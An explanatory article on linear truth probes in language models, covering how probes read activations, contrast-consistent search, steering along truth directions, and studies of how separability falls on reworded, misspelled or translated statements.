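# Linear truth probes in language models and how separability falls on out-of-distribution inputs

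## How is truth read from a language model's activations?

A truth probe is a small classifier that takes numbers from inside a language model and predicts from them whether a statement is true. Researchers build these probes because language models sometimes write false sentences as fluently and confidently as true ones, which makes the false ones hard to spot from the text alone. In *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, Azaria and Mitchell (2023) proposed running a probe alongside a model and marking or deleting the sentences that the probe scores as false. Truth probes do well on plain, familiar sentences but worse on strangely worded ones, and how to interpret that decline depends a good deal on what the probes measure.

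The sentences "The city of Paris is in France." and "The city of Paris is in Japan." follow a template from *The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023), which pairs large cities with right and wrong countries. Marks and Tegmark drew the wrong countries in proportion to how often each country appears in the true sentences. Otherwise, sentences ending in "China" might be true more often than not, and a classifier could score well by spotting the word.

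### From a sentence to an activation

A language model first splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each of the two sentences is about eight tokens long, including the full stop. The model then turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers), which is the starting state of the residual stream. *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control* (2025) describes this stream as a channel that all parts of the model share, with one running vector per token.

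The model's layers then work on that vector in order. Each layer has attention heads, which bring in information from other tokens, and a feed-forward network, which processes each token separately. Both add their output to the stream. In simplified form, the update that *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) gives for one layer is

new vector = old vector + attention output + feed-forward output

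where the feed-forward network reads the stream after attention has added its part. The vector after layer 20 is therefore the starting vector plus everything that twenty layers have added to it. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final token into probabilities for the next token.

An activation here is the vector for one token at one layer. Llama 3.1 8B, a mid-sized open model from Meta that much of this research uses, has 32 layers and 4,096 numbers in each vector (Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, 2026, *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*). An eight-token sentence about Paris therefore produces 256 activations, or roughly a million numbers. A truth probe usually reads only one of these activations.

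The choice of token is the easier one. These models process text from left to right, and attention at any token reaches only that token and the ones before it. The activations over "The city of Paris is in" are therefore the same at every layer whether the next word is "France" or "Japan", so they cannot reflect whether the sentence is true. Only the last position has access to the whole input, as *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) notes of this design in general. Poulis and colleagues read the closing full stop for that reason. Marks and Tegmark had a further reason to prefer the full stop to the country name. Over the name, the largest differences between activations sometimes concern the name itself, so sentences ending in "China" cluster together whether they are true or false.

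Researchers agree less on which layer to read. Azaria and Mitchell reasoned that the last layer mostly encodes information about the next token and the early layers mostly encode low-level properties of the text, so they tried five layers from the middle upward. *LUMOS* (2026), which still uses their classifier, tests each layer and keeps the one that scores best on held-out data. Poulis and colleagues instead train a separate probe at every layer, arguing that a single layer may show only a passing stage of the computation.

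### The linear probe

Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, introduced the tool for image-recognition networks and compared it to a thermometer: something that takes a measurement at one place and does not affect what it measures. The network keeps its weights, and only the probe learns. For a true-or-false question the probe is

p = σ(w·h + b)

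Here h is the activation, w is a list of weights of the same length, and b is a constant. The product w·h multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results. The sigmoid function, σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), converts the score w·h + b into a number p between 0 and 1, which can serve as the probability that the statement is true. A score of zero gives a probability of 0.5.

To train the probe, a researcher runs a few hundred or a few thousand labelled statements through the model and stores the resulting activations. An optimiser then adjusts w and b to reduce the cross-entropy, which is the average of −log(q), where q is the probability the probe gives to the correct label. This procedure is called logistic regression, and Alain and Bengio point out that the optimiser cannot get stuck in a poor local solution.

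Each activation is a point in a space of 4,096 dimensions. The points where w·h + b equals zero form a flat boundary, like a straight line on a sheet of paper. The vector w, called the truth direction, is perpendicular to this boundary and points to the side that the probe labels true. Dividing a point's score by the length of w gives the point's distance from the boundary. Poulis and colleagues subtract the average activation from every point before training and leave out b, which forces the boundary through the mean of the data.

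A probe with this many dimensions can overfit. Poulis and colleagues train on 1,116 of their plain city statements, far fewer than the 4,096 weights in w. With more weights than statements, a flat boundary can nearly always split the training set perfectly, even if the labels were assigned by coin toss. A perfect training score is therefore no evidence that the probe reflects a real pattern, and the probe has to be tested on statements left out of training. Alain and Bengio had already warned of this and suggested using fewer features.

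### Difference-in-means

There is a way to get a truth direction with no optimiser at all. Average the activations of the true statements, average those of the false ones, and subtract:

θ = μ(true) − μ(false)

Marks and Tegmark use this vector in place of w. Their argument for it is easiest to follow in two dimensions, with invented numbers. Suppose that truth moves an activation by (1, 0) and falsehood by (−1, 0). Suppose also that the subject moves it, by (2, 2) for sentences about Paris and by (−2, −2) for sentences about Tokyo. Adding the two movements gives four activations:

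| Statement | Label | Activation h | Score along θ = (2, 0) | Score along w = (1, −1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | true | (3, 2) | 6 | 1 |
| Tokyo is in Japan | true | (−1, −2) | −2 | 1 |
| Paris is in Japan | false | (1, 2) | 2 | −1 |
| Tokyo is in France | false | (−3, −2) | −6 | −1 |

The true statements average (1, 0) and the false ones (−1, 0), so θ is (2, 0), which is exactly the direction in which the activations change with truth. But θ classifies these statements badly. The subject also affects the score, so the true sentence about Tokyo scores below the false sentence about Paris. Logistic regression finds the direction (1, −1), which cancels the subject's effect and separates all four statements. With w = (1, −1) and b = 0, the true statements get p = σ(1) = 0.73 and the false ones p = σ(−1) = 0.27.

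So the classifier that separates the statements better gives a worse estimate of the direction in which the model represents truth. Marks and Tegmark handle this by correcting θ when the test statements come from the same source as the training statements. They use p = σ(θ·Σ⁻¹h), where the matrix Σ describes how activations vary among statements with the same label. Multiplying by Σ⁻¹ gives less weight to directions in which that variation is large. In the example, a little random scatter makes Σ invertible, and the corrected direction is then almost exactly (1, −1). For statements from a new source, Marks and Tegmark use plain θ, since there is no reason to think that the old variation still applies.

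### A neural network, and a question put to the model

Azaria and Mitchell's classifier is a small nonlinear neural network. It has three hidden layers of 256, 128 and 64 units, each of which outputs zero when its input is negative (the ReLU function), followed by a sigmoid. For an activation of 4,096 numbers, the network has about 1.09 million adjustable parameters, while a linear probe has 4,097, including its constant. The network's boundary can bend, so it could separate true statements from false ones even if the true ones lay on both sides of the false ones, which a flat boundary could not do. If the network succeeds where a linear probe fails, the activations carry the information, but not along a single direction.

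P(True) does without activations. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, showed a model a question with a proposed answer, offered the options "(A) True" and "(B) False", and read off the probability that the model gave to each letter. Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, a study from Meta and the University of Zurich, adapted the prompt to single statements. Their version gives the statement, asks whether it is "(A) correct" or "(B) incorrect", and breaks off after an opening bracket, so that the natural next token is a letter. Six worked examples come before it. Because some probability always goes to other tokens, Haller and colleagues normalise:

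P(True) = p(A) / (p(A) + p(B))

If the model gives 0.6 to A and 0.2 to B, P(True) is 0.75. The method has no weights to train, but the model must be able to follow the format. A low score may reflect trouble with the question as much as with the fact.

### Scoring the probes

These methods produce scores on different scales, so a cut-off that suits one may not suit another. Most work on separability therefore reports the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), sometimes shortened to AUC. The AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen true statement scores higher than a randomly chosen false one, counting ties as half. It is 1 for perfect separation and 0.5 for guessing.

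Suppose that three true statements score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and three false ones score 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2. Pairing each true statement with each false one gives nine pairs. The true statement scores higher in eight of them, all except the pair scoring 0.4 and 0.6. The AUROC is this fraction, 8/9, or about 0.89.

Halving all six scores leaves the AUROC at 0.89, because their order doesn't change. Accuracy with a cut-off at 0.5 would fall from four out of six to three out of six, because every statement would now count as false. Kadavath and colleagues write that the AUROC captures discriminative power but is "indifferent to calibration", so it doesn't measure whether statements with a score of 0.7 are true 70% of the time. The AUROC can also fall below 0.5. A value near 0 means that the scores separate true from false almost perfectly, but with false statements scoring higher.

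### Whose truth?

The AUROC compares scores with labels, which in this research record whether each statement is factually true. "The city of Paris is in France" is labeled true because Paris is in France. Haller and colleagues say explicitly that by truth they do not mean agreement with any hidden belief of the model. Marks and Tegmark consider only simple, undisputed factual statements, leaving out deceptive opinions and answers to questions. They concede that with such simple statements they cannot distinguish "true" from "widely believed".

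A model's beliefs, if it has any, may differ from the truth. Azaria and Mitchell give the example of Tiztoutine, a town in Morocco that a model may place in Niger. If a model had thoroughly absorbed that mistake, a probe that read its belief without error would score "Tiztoutine is in Niger" as true, and the experimenter would count this as a failure of the probe. Azaria and Mitchell still describe their classifier as finding what the model "believes", and the quotation marks are theirs. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, dispute that probes of this kind would measure beliefs even if language models had them. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) treats it as an open hypothesis that models track truth, but allows that they may have nothing worth calling a belief. Other researchers study outputs instead. Smolin (2026), in *Beliefs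 and Behavior in Language Models*, asks whether a single hidden quantity, inferred from a model's answers, predicts its answers to new prompts.

The truth of a statement is also easy to confuse with the correctness of the model's own answer. The question "What country is Paris in?" is neither true nor false, but a model can answer it correctly or incorrectly. Kadavath and colleagues trained models to predict whether a model will answer a question correctly, and noted that such a predictor might only be learning how hard questions are in general. Poulis and colleagues also distinguish the truth of an input from the correctness of an output, and they study the input. P(True) can apply to either, since the proposed answer may come from a person or from the model.

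### Frozen probes and refitted probes

Researchers can test a probe on reworded statements in two ways. They can use a frozen probe, which keeps the weights it learned on the original statements, or a refitted probe, which they train from scratch on some of the reworded statements and test on others.

The two tests can disagree completely, as the Paris and Tokyo example shows. The probe w = (1, −1) with b = 0 separated the four original statements. The table lists three ways that rewording could affect the activations. The results in the refitted column hold if the held-out statements behave like those in the new training set.

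| What rewording does to the activations | AUROC, frozen | AUROC, refitted |
|---|---|---|
| Moves every activation by (0, 3) | 1 | 1 |
| Truth now moves activations by (0, 1) and falsehood by (0, −1) | 0 | 1 |
| Truth and falsehood no longer move activations at all | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Under the uniform shift, the frozen probe gives all four statements negative scores and labels them all false. Its AUROC is still perfect because the true statements score higher than the false ones. When the direction that encodes truth changes, the frozen probe scores the false statement above the true one in every pair, but the activations are as separable as before and a new probe can classify them correctly. Refitting fails to help only when the activations no longer vary with truth.

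Azaria and Mitchell tested a frozen probe, training it on five subjects, such as animals and inventions, and testing it unchanged on a sixth. Haller and colleagues instead refit the probe on each altered set of statements. They divide the set into six parts, train on five, test on the remaining one, and rotate. They choose the layer using the original statements, however, so they could miss a truth signal that had moved to a different layer. They also maintain that testing a frozen probe "tells us nothing about how generally the LLM can deploy its knowledge". This claim is too strong, because a frozen probe that succeeds shows that a boundary between true and false statements exists in the new activations. Failure is ambiguous, because a different boundary might still separate them. A study therefore has to refit the probe before it can attribute the failure to the model rather than only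 to the probe.

### Unfamiliar to the model, or to the probe

Both camps describe their test statements as out-of-distribution (OOD), which means unlike the data a system was trained on. That system could be either the language model, which was pre-trained on an enormous body of text, or the probe, which was trained on perhaps a thousand labelled activations.

Azaria and Mitchell call data out-of-distribution (OOD) when its subject is missing from the probe's training set. "The atomic number of Hydrogen is 1" is OOD in this sense for a probe trained only on cities, though the model's pre-training data very likely included the fact many times in similar words. Haller and colleagues call data OOD when it is unlike the pre-training data. They seldom have access to that data, so they use the model's perplexity, a measure of how poorly it predicts a text, as a stand-in. A sentence about Paris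 full of typing errors is OOD in their sense, even if the probe has been refitted on hundreds of other sentences with the same sort of errors. When a probe is trained on clean sentences and tested on misspelled ones without refitting, the test sentences differ from both the probe's training set and the pre-training data, and AUROC alone cannot show which difference hurt performance.

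## What shows that true and false statements separate inside a model?

Four groups published the main evidence between December 2022 and October 2023. They used different models, data and probes, and the results were clearest for the simplest statements.

### Truth without labels

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, looked for a truth direction without using labels that marked statements as true or false. They worried that models trained to imitate people would also imitate people's mistakes, and that people might one day be unable to supply correct labels. Instead of labels, they used the fact that a statement and its negation cannot both be true. Their method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), takes a question such as "Are cats mammals?" and writes it out twice, once with the answer "Yes" and once with "No", so that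 one of the two texts must be true.

The two texts also differ in their last word. To remove that difference, Burns and colleagues subtract the average "Yes" activation from every "Yes" text and the average "No" activation from every "No" text. They then fit a linear probe, whose outputs for the two texts are p⁺ and p⁻, by minimising the average of

[p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The squared bracket penalises a pair's two probabilities when they don't add up to 1. Alone, it would let the probe answer 0.5 every time, which the minimum term penalises. Outputs of 0.9 and 0.2 give a loss of 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, while 0.5 and 0.5 give 0.25. Nothing in the formula refers to truth, so a probe could also get a low loss by tracking any other property that exactly one text in each pair has.

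Burns and colleagues tested contrast-consistent search (CCS) on ten datasets, including film reviews, news topics and common-sense questions. Averaged over five models, CCS reached 71.2% accuracy, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers and 83.7% for logistic regression trained with labels. Its training loss is the same if the probe swaps true and false, so they scored whichever reading was more accurate.

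Burns and colleagues also put a series of wrongly answered questions before each test question. For UnifiedQA, a question-answering model, this cut the accuracy of the direct answers from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the accuracy of CCS rose from 82.1% to 83.8%. The model seems to still represent the truth when its output is wrong. The unusual format may have caused the drop, though, because they note that correctly answered questions had a similar effect.

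### New subjects, and single attention heads

Azaria and Mitchell posted their paper in April 2023. Their dataset has 6,084 sentences. Their classifier's accuracy on the subject left out of training averaged 71% for OPT-6.7B, an open model from Meta, and 83% for Llama 2 7B, using the best layer of each. The Llama figure ranges from 92% for cities to 69% for chemical elements, which they attribute to how much text about each subject was in the model's training data. The same classifier scored only 54% on sentence representations from BERT, an older and smaller language model, which makes it less likely that the wording of the sentences revealed the labels.

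Accuracy was lower on 245 sentences that OPT had written itself, at 64% for the best layer, or 71% after Azaria and Mitchell raised the cut-off. They suspected these freer sentences were less clearly true or false. For example, their judges marked "Brink is a river" as false, although a brink can be a river bank.

In *Inference-Time Intervention*, Li, Patel and colleagues (2023) trained a separate linear probe on the output of each attention head in LLaMA 7B. They used TruthfulQA, a benchmark of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions. Probes on many heads did no better than chance, but the probe on the best head distinguished true answers from false ones with 83.3% accuracy.

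Li and colleagues report a gap of about 40 percentage points between the probe's classification accuracy and the model's accuracy when answering questions, which they interpret as knowledge that the model has but doesn't express. The comparison favours the probe, though. TruthfulQA supplies on average 4.1 false answers and 3.2 true ones per question, so a probe that labelled every answer false would be right about 56% of the time. The model has no similar baseline because it has to write its own answers.

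Li and colleagues' other experiment is better evidence that the directions affect the model's answers. They pushed the outputs of selected attention heads towards the "true" side while the model wrote. The share of truthful answers rose from 31.6% to 45.1% when they pushed along the difference between the true and false averages, and to 36.3% when they used the probe's weights as the direction. Pushing in a random direction gave 32.3%.

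### Simple statements, drawn in two dimensions

In October 2023, Marks and Tegmark responded to complaints that earlier probes failed in basic ways, such as on sentences containing "not". They wrote statements so simple that the model almost certainly had the relevant knowledge. Besides the city sentences, they made 354 statements about Spanish words ("The Spanish word 'carne' means 'meat'"), 1,980 comparisons such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four", and another 1,980 using "smaller". They added negated versions, 1,500 sentences that joined two city statements with "and", and 1,500 that used "or". For further tests, they used three messier collections from earlier work, the largest with 31,960 statements.

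To find where a model stores information relevant to a statement's truth, Marks and Tegmark gave it two labelled examples followed by "The city of Chicago is in Canada. This statement is:". They then replaced one activation at a time with the matching activation from a prompt about Toronto, and measured how far the answer moved from "FALSE" towards "TRUE". In Llama 2 13B, replacements mattered at the city's name, at the end of the statement including its full stop, and at the end of the prompt, where the model answers. Since a full stop has no content, the activation there probably summarises the statement.

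Marks and Tegmark plotted these activations using principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which a set of points varies most. In the 13B and 70B versions of Llama 2, true and false statements formed separate clusters along just the top two directions. The analysis doesn't use the labels, so the clusters can't result from overfitting to them. But the statements within each dataset differ in little besides their truth, which makes truth much more likely to be the main source of variation.

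How the statements separated depended on model size. In the 7B model, number comparisons clustered by superficial features, such as whether the sentence contained "eighty". In the 13B model, true and false comparisons separated, but the direction that pointed to true for "larger" pointed to false for "smaller". A model would produce this pattern if it represented whether the first number was larger rather than whether the sentence was true. Only the 70B model separated both sets along a common direction. Marks and Tegmark conclude that larger models represent more abstract properties, though the trend comes from only three models in one family.

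Probes can also transfer between subjects. Marks and Tegmark trained probes on statements that one number is larger or smaller than another, then applied them without retraining to statements about Spanish words. In the 13B and 70B models, these probes were more than 95% accurate, although the two datasets share neither subject nor sentence structure. Probes generalised better in larger models and when the training data included opposites, such as "larger" together with "smaller".

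### Truth or plausibility?

A language model's basic job is to predict likely text, and true sentences are often likelier than false ones. A probe could therefore score well by reading how plausible a sentence is. Marks and Tegmark checked how closely truth and log-probability went together for Llama 2 70B:

| Dataset | A true example | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Cities | The city of Paris is in France. | 0.85 |
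| Cities, negated | The city of Paris is not in Japan. | −0.63 |
| Spanish words | The Spanish word 'carne' means 'meat'. | 0.95 |
| Spanish words, negated | The Spanish word 'nariz' does not mean 'giraffe'. | −0.89 |

The negated sets reverse the relationship because, after "The city of Paris is not in", the model still considers "France" the likeliest country.

They then built a dataset called "likely", with 10,000 passages of nonfactual text generated by LLaMA 13B. Each passage ends in either the model's most probable next token or its 100th most probable. A probe trained on these passages learns plausibility, not facts. It was accurate on the Spanish words, but worse than chance on some of the datasets where true statements tend to be improbable. So the better truth probes must detect more than plausibility. Plausibility could still contribute, especially to a probe trained only on plain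 city sentences, where it is closely correlated with truth.

### Changing the model's verdict

A probe may pick up information that the model itself never uses. To test for this, Marks and Tegmark showed the model two labelled Spanish translations and a third for it to judge. They then added the truth direction to the activations at the end of a false statement, scaling it so that the probe would see the average false statement as an average true one. With D standing for the average of P("TRUE") − P("FALSE"), they measured

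effect = (D after the shift − D for false statements) / (D for true statements − D for false statements)

Suppose that D is 0.6 for true statements and −0.6 for false ones, and that the shift raises it from −0.6 to 0.42. The effect is then 1.02 / 1.2 = 0.85. An effect of 1 means that the model calls false statements true as confidently as it does genuinely true ones. These are some of the measured effects:

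| Training data | Direction | Llama 2 13B | Llama 2 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | logistic regression | 0.13 | 0.55 |
| Cities | difference-in-means | 0.77 | 0.58 |
| Cities, plain and negated | logistic regression | 0.33 | 0.61 |
| Cities, plain and negated | difference-in-means | 0.85 | 0.81 |
| "Likely" | logistic regression | 0.05 | 0.18 |
| "Likely" | difference-in-means | 0.70 | 0.68 |

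The two methods classified the Spanish words about equally well, but their directions had very different effects in the 13B model. High classification accuracy therefore does not reliably indicate whether a model uses a direction.

The last row complicates the result because a direction learned from plausibility alone worked nearly as well as one learned from plain city statements, and in the 70B model it worked better. Marks and Tegmark point to the 0.95 correlation between truth and plausibility among the Spanish words, so this test can hardly tell the two apart. Shifts from true to false separated the two better. The difference-in-means direction from plain and negated cities had effects of 0.97 and 0.95 in the two models, against 0.54 and 0.27 for "likely". Repeating the experiment on negated translations would have been a stricter test.

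### Why would training produce a truth direction?

Language models are trained to predict the next token, not to judge facts, but Azaria and Mitchell suggested that judging facts helps with prediction. "The sun orbits the Earth" may well be followed by a remark that this is an old misconception, while "The Earth orbits the sun" is more likely to be followed by a sentence about other planets.

Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, built a related idea into a model small enough to analyse. They start from the idea that true statements tend to appear near other true statements, and false ones near other false ones. Each training example consists of two subjects, each followed by an attribute, such as "capital of France", "Paris", "Churchill's nationality", "British". With probability ρ both attributes are correct, and otherwise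 both are random. A network that has memorised the facts can use the first pair to estimate how likely the second attribute is to match the memorised one. If there are very many possible attributes, this reduces prediction loss by one bit per example when half of the examples are true, and by about 0.08 bits when 99% are.

The network has one layer, which averages contributions from the tokens it has read. Training gives these contributions a simple form. With all strengths set to 1, "capital of France" contributes

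− France + Paris

where each name stands for a vector at right angles to the others. The token "Paris" contributes + France − Paris, so a true pair cancels out completely. If the attribute is "Rome", it contributes + Italy − Rome, and the sum is

− France + Paris + Italy − Rome

which has length 2. False pairs thus leave a long vector and true pairs a short one. A linear probe can't use this yet, because the false pairs surround the true ones on all sides and no flat boundary cuts out the middle of a cloud.

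Normalisation, a standard step that divides the whole vector by its length, solves the problem. Suppose every example also contains the same component of length 1. After a true pair, the total length is 1, so the component stays at 1. After a false pair, the total length is √(1² + 2²) ≈ 2.24, so normalisation shrinks the component to 0.45. A threshold on this component now separates true from false. Ravfogel and colleagues prove that a network with weights of this form has a linear truth direction with normalisation but not without it. Normalisation also makes the network's next prediction more confident after a true pair, which lowers the training loss.

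A less restricted one-layer network, trained on 512 subjects with 99% of the examples true, memorised the facts within 1,000 batches. The truth direction appeared only after about 7,500 batches, and quite abruptly. It still emerged when 99.9% of the examples were true, but never when all of them were.

How much of this applies to large models is uncertain, and Ravfogel and colleagues call their network a proof of concept. One prediction did hold up in Llama 3 8B, which gave the correct answer to the next sentence a probability 4.55 times lower after two false sentences than after two true ones. The evidence that falsehoods cluster in real text is weaker. In a corpus of news articles, events labelled as certainly false occurred together about twice as often as chance would predict. But these labels record whether an event happened according to the article, so a true sentence such as "The minister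 did not resign" can contain a "false" event.

The cancellation also depends on the network retrieving "Paris" when it reads "capital of France". Subjects in the toy world are single tokens, so they have no alternative wordings. If the truth signal in a real model arises in this way, wording that disrupted the retrieval would also weaken the signal.

### Not every model has one

Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, first checked whether probes create a truth direction that isn't in the model. They replaced the weights of Llama 3.1 8B with random numbers and trained four kinds of probe on statements about animals. On held-out statements, the probes' AUROC was between 0.50 and 0.58. With the original weights, all four probes scored 1.0.

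Bao and colleagues then trained probes on plain statements about six subjects and tested them, without retraining, on the negated versions. The probes failed on all six subjects in Llama 2 7B. They succeeded on four in Llama 2 13B and Llama 3.1 8B, on five in Llama 3.1 70B, and on all six in its instruction-tuned version. Bao and colleagues infer that consistent truth directions emerge only in more capable models. However, they counted any AUROC above 0.5 as success, which is a low bar, and the models differ in training data as well as capability. A model that fails this test can still carry information about truth, since Azaria and Mitchell got their 83% from Llama 2 7B.

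Even a good direction can let most wrong answers through. Bao and colleagues had Llama 3.1 8B answer trivia questions and kept only the answers that a probe trained on simple statements accepted. Accuracy rose from 55.3% to 64.1%. By those figures, the probe kept about 93% of the correct answers but rejected only about 35% of the wrong ones.

### Familiar wording throughout

A simple probe can distinguish true from false statements when they are clearly worded, and in the larger Llama models a single direction often separates them across several subjects. The experiments varied the subject, the logical form or the task, but none systematically reworded known facts while keeping the meaning. They therefore don't show whether the separation depends on the fact itself or on its familiar phrasing.

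Azaria and Mitchell tried a few variations by hand. Their classifier gave "Kevin Durant is a basketball player" a score of 0.99, the same sentence with the name misspelled as "Duarnt" 0.71, and "Kevin Durant is a basketeer", which uses a rare word for the same profession, 0.05. OPT may not have known the word "basketeer", and a handful of sentences is too few to tell whether it lacked the fact or the word.

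## How is a statement made unfamiliar without changing what it says?

In October 2025, Haller and colleagues ran a large-scale version of the test in which Azaria and Mitchell had misspelled Kevin Durant's name. They took statements with known labels, changed the wording of each by a fixed rule, refitted the probes, and measured how well the probes still separated true statements from false ones. They trained more than 2,000 probes on ten models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. How much their results can show depends on whether the changes make a statement less familiar without altering its meaning.

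### The statements

The simplest of the four datasets is True-False, Azaria and Mitchell's collection of plain sentences about cities, animals and other subjects. The other three are question benchmarks. MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding) has four-option multiple-choice exam questions on 57 topics, from anatomy to professional law. OpenBookQA has science questions that often need some reasoning as well as recall. TruthfulQA, which Li and colleagues also used, has questions about common misconceptions.

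Haller and colleagues turn a question into a true or false text by joining it to one of its candidate answers. "What country is Paris in? France" would count as true, and the same question followed by "Japan" as false. In three of the four datasets, the label therefore records whether an answer is correct rather than whether a free-standing sentence is true. The texts also vary a lot in length: some of the history questions in MMLU run to more than 200 words. One typo affects a long text much less than a short one.

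### Five kinds of change

The table applies each rule to "The city of Paris is in France."

| Change | Rule | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Typos | Substitute, delete or insert 1 to 5 characters at random positions | The city of Pariw is in Frnce. |
| Punctuation | Insert a mark every 25, 20, 15, 10 or 5 characters | The c;ity o;f Par;is is; in F;rance;. |
| "Yoda" word order | Move the end of the clause to the front | In France, the city of Paris is. |
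| Translation | Translate into French or Spanish by machine | La ville de Paris est en France. |
| Negation | Negate the verb | The city of Paris is not in France. |

The typos and the punctuation come from AugLy, an open-source library for distorting text. Both have several levels of intensity, so an experimenter can distort the text more while keeping everything else the same. The punctuation rule ignores word boundaries, so even at its mildest setting, with one mark after 25 characters, the example becomes "The city of Paris is in F;rance."

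Edits this small can matter because of how models split text into tokens. *perturber* (2026), which describes a tool for making such edits, explains that a typo breaks a common word into unusual pieces. A model that reads "Paris" as a single token might read "Pariw" as "Par" and "iw". It then has to identify the city from two tokens it has rarely, if ever, seen together.

The Yoda rule comes from *NL-Augmenter*, a library of text transformations by Dhole, Gangal and colleagues (2021). The rule keeps the words and produces a grammatical sentence, but in an order that English writers seldom use. Haller and colleagues translated the statements with NLLB-200, Meta's machine-translation model. Translation replaces nearly every word but can still produce ordinary French.

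Negation doesn't belong in this list because it reverses the truth value, as in "The city of Paris is not in France", which is false. Haller and colleagues acknowledge this but still group negation with the meaning-preserving changes. Negation is also an easier test for a refitted probe than it looks. When every sentence in the set contains "not", the probe can learn whether the city and the country belong together and then swap the labels. Its AUROC would be just as high if the activations didn't reflect the word "not" at all. P(True) can't benefit in this way because it has no weights to refit.

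### Perplexity

To put such different changes on a common scale, Haller and colleagues used perplexity, their stand-in for distance from the pre-training data:

PPL = exp( −(1/N) · Σ log pᵢ )

Here N is the number of tokens, and pᵢ is the probability the model assigned to token i given the tokens before it. If a model has learned the patterns in its training data well, text unlike that data should get low probabilities and therefore a high perplexity.

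Suppose a text has four tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25. Their product is 1/64, so the perplexity is the fourth root of 64, or about 2.8. On average, the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 2.8 equally likely tokens. If a typo lowers the last probability to 0.001, the perplexity rises to about 11. In a 40-token text with otherwise similar probabilities, the same typo would raise it only from 2.8 to 3.2.

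Perplexity also depends on things other than wording. "The city of Paris is in Japan" is more surprising than the true version, though equally plain. In *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, Dies, Maynard and colleagues (2025) ranked several kinds of statement by the probabilities that 21 models gave to their key words. On average, true statements were the most familiar, followed by false ones, then fictional ones such as "The city of Bikini Bottom is located in the Pacific Ocean", and finally statements about invented places, such as "The city of Norminsk is located in Jamoates". This problem should largely cancel out for Haller and colleagues, because they average perplexity over a whole dataset and each altered version contains the same true and false statements.

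A single outlier can also distort the average perplexity. If 99 statements have a perplexity of 20 and one has a perplexity of 2,000, the average is about 40, although no statement has a perplexity near 40.

Translation most clearly shows the limits of perplexity as a measure of unfamiliarity. Haller and colleagues found that translating statements lowered separability without measurably raising perplexity. Perplexity measures how predictable the text is, not how often the model has seen the fact expressed that way. A model trained on plenty of French can easily predict a French sentence even if its training data stated the fact mainly in English.

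### A check against the training data

A more direct way to measure familiarity is to look in the training data itself, and the OLMo models have a public training corpus called Dolma. Haller and colleagues searched it for 6-grams, which are runs of six consecutive tokens, and gave each statement the score

log( (1/m) · Σ c(gᵢ) )

where m is the number of 6-grams in the statement and c(gᵢ) is how often each one occurs in the corpus. The Paris sentence has eight tokens and so contains three 6-grams. If they occurred 120, 30 and 0 times, the average would be 50 and the score about 3.9.

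This measure is very sensitive to small edits in short sentences. "Paris" is the fourth of the eight tokens, so all three runs include it, and misspelling it changes all of them. If none of the new runs occurs in the corpus, the average is zero and its logarithm is undefined, so such sentences need special treatment.

Across the altered versions of True-False, the correlation between this score and OLMo's average perplexity was −0.69. Versions with more matches in the training data had lower perplexity, as expected if perplexity is a reasonable stand-in. This evidence is weak because the reported ten degrees of freedom imply only twelve versions, which gives a rough 95% confidence interval of −0.91 to −0.19. The versions also aren't independent, since several apply the same change at different strengths.

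The figures that Haller and colleagues give for individual MMLU topics, with perplexities from Llama 3.1 8B, follow the same pattern but with large exceptions. Professional medicine has the lowest perplexity, 5.0, and one of the highest 6-gram scores, 10.2. However, formal logic and moral scenarios have similar perplexities, 12.3 and 13.3, but very different scores, 3.4 and 11.8. So perplexity seems good enough to rank text with a few typos below text with many, but too coarse to compare datasets that differ by a few points.

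Dies and colleagues instead made statements unfamiliar by using invented names. The names' pairs of adjacent letters are about as common as those in the statements being imitated. "Norminsk", from a dataset that two of the researchers had published earlier, looks like a city but should be absent from any training data. This gives good control over familiarity, but it can't show what happens when a known fact is worded strangely, because there are no known facts about an invented city.

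### The robustness slope

Haller and colleagues plot each altered dataset as a point, using its average perplexity and its AUROC. For each combination of model, dataset and probe, they fit a straight line through the points and use its slope as their measure of robustness. A steeper downward slope means that separability falls faster as the text becomes less familiar to the model.

They call this slope standardised, but their numbers don't fit that description. In a regression with one predictor, the slope is

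slope = r · (spread of AUROC / spread of perplexity)

where r is the correlation and "spread" means the standard deviation. Standardising sets both spreads to 1, so the slope equals r and has to lie between −1 and 1. The published slopes go as low as −5.30, for Llama 3.1 70B on MMLU. Standardising only the perplexities wouldn't allow this value either. An AUROC lies between 0 and 1, so its spread can't exceed 0.5, and nor could the slope's size. The slopes must be on some other scale, possibly percentage points of AUROC per unit of perplexity.

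Full standardisation would in any case have been a poor choice, because the slope would then equal the correlation, which measures how closely the points follow a line rather than how much separability is lost. A model whose AUROC fell in a straight line from 0.95 to 0.94 would get a slope of −1, the worst possible, and so would one whose AUROC fell in a straight line from 0.95 to 0.55.

Slopes in raw units have a different weakness, because they depend on how much the changes raise perplexity as well as how much AUROC falls. Suppose AUROC falls from 0.95 to 0.75 for two models, but perplexity rises from 20 to 60 for the first and from 10 to 14 for the second. The first loses 0.5 percentage points per unit of perplexity and the second loses 5, although their AUROC falls equally. A model that predicts text well, or a dataset of long passages in which a few typos barely affect the average,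 could look brittle because its perplexity moves less. Comparisons between models of different sizes, or between short and long questions, therefore need particular care.

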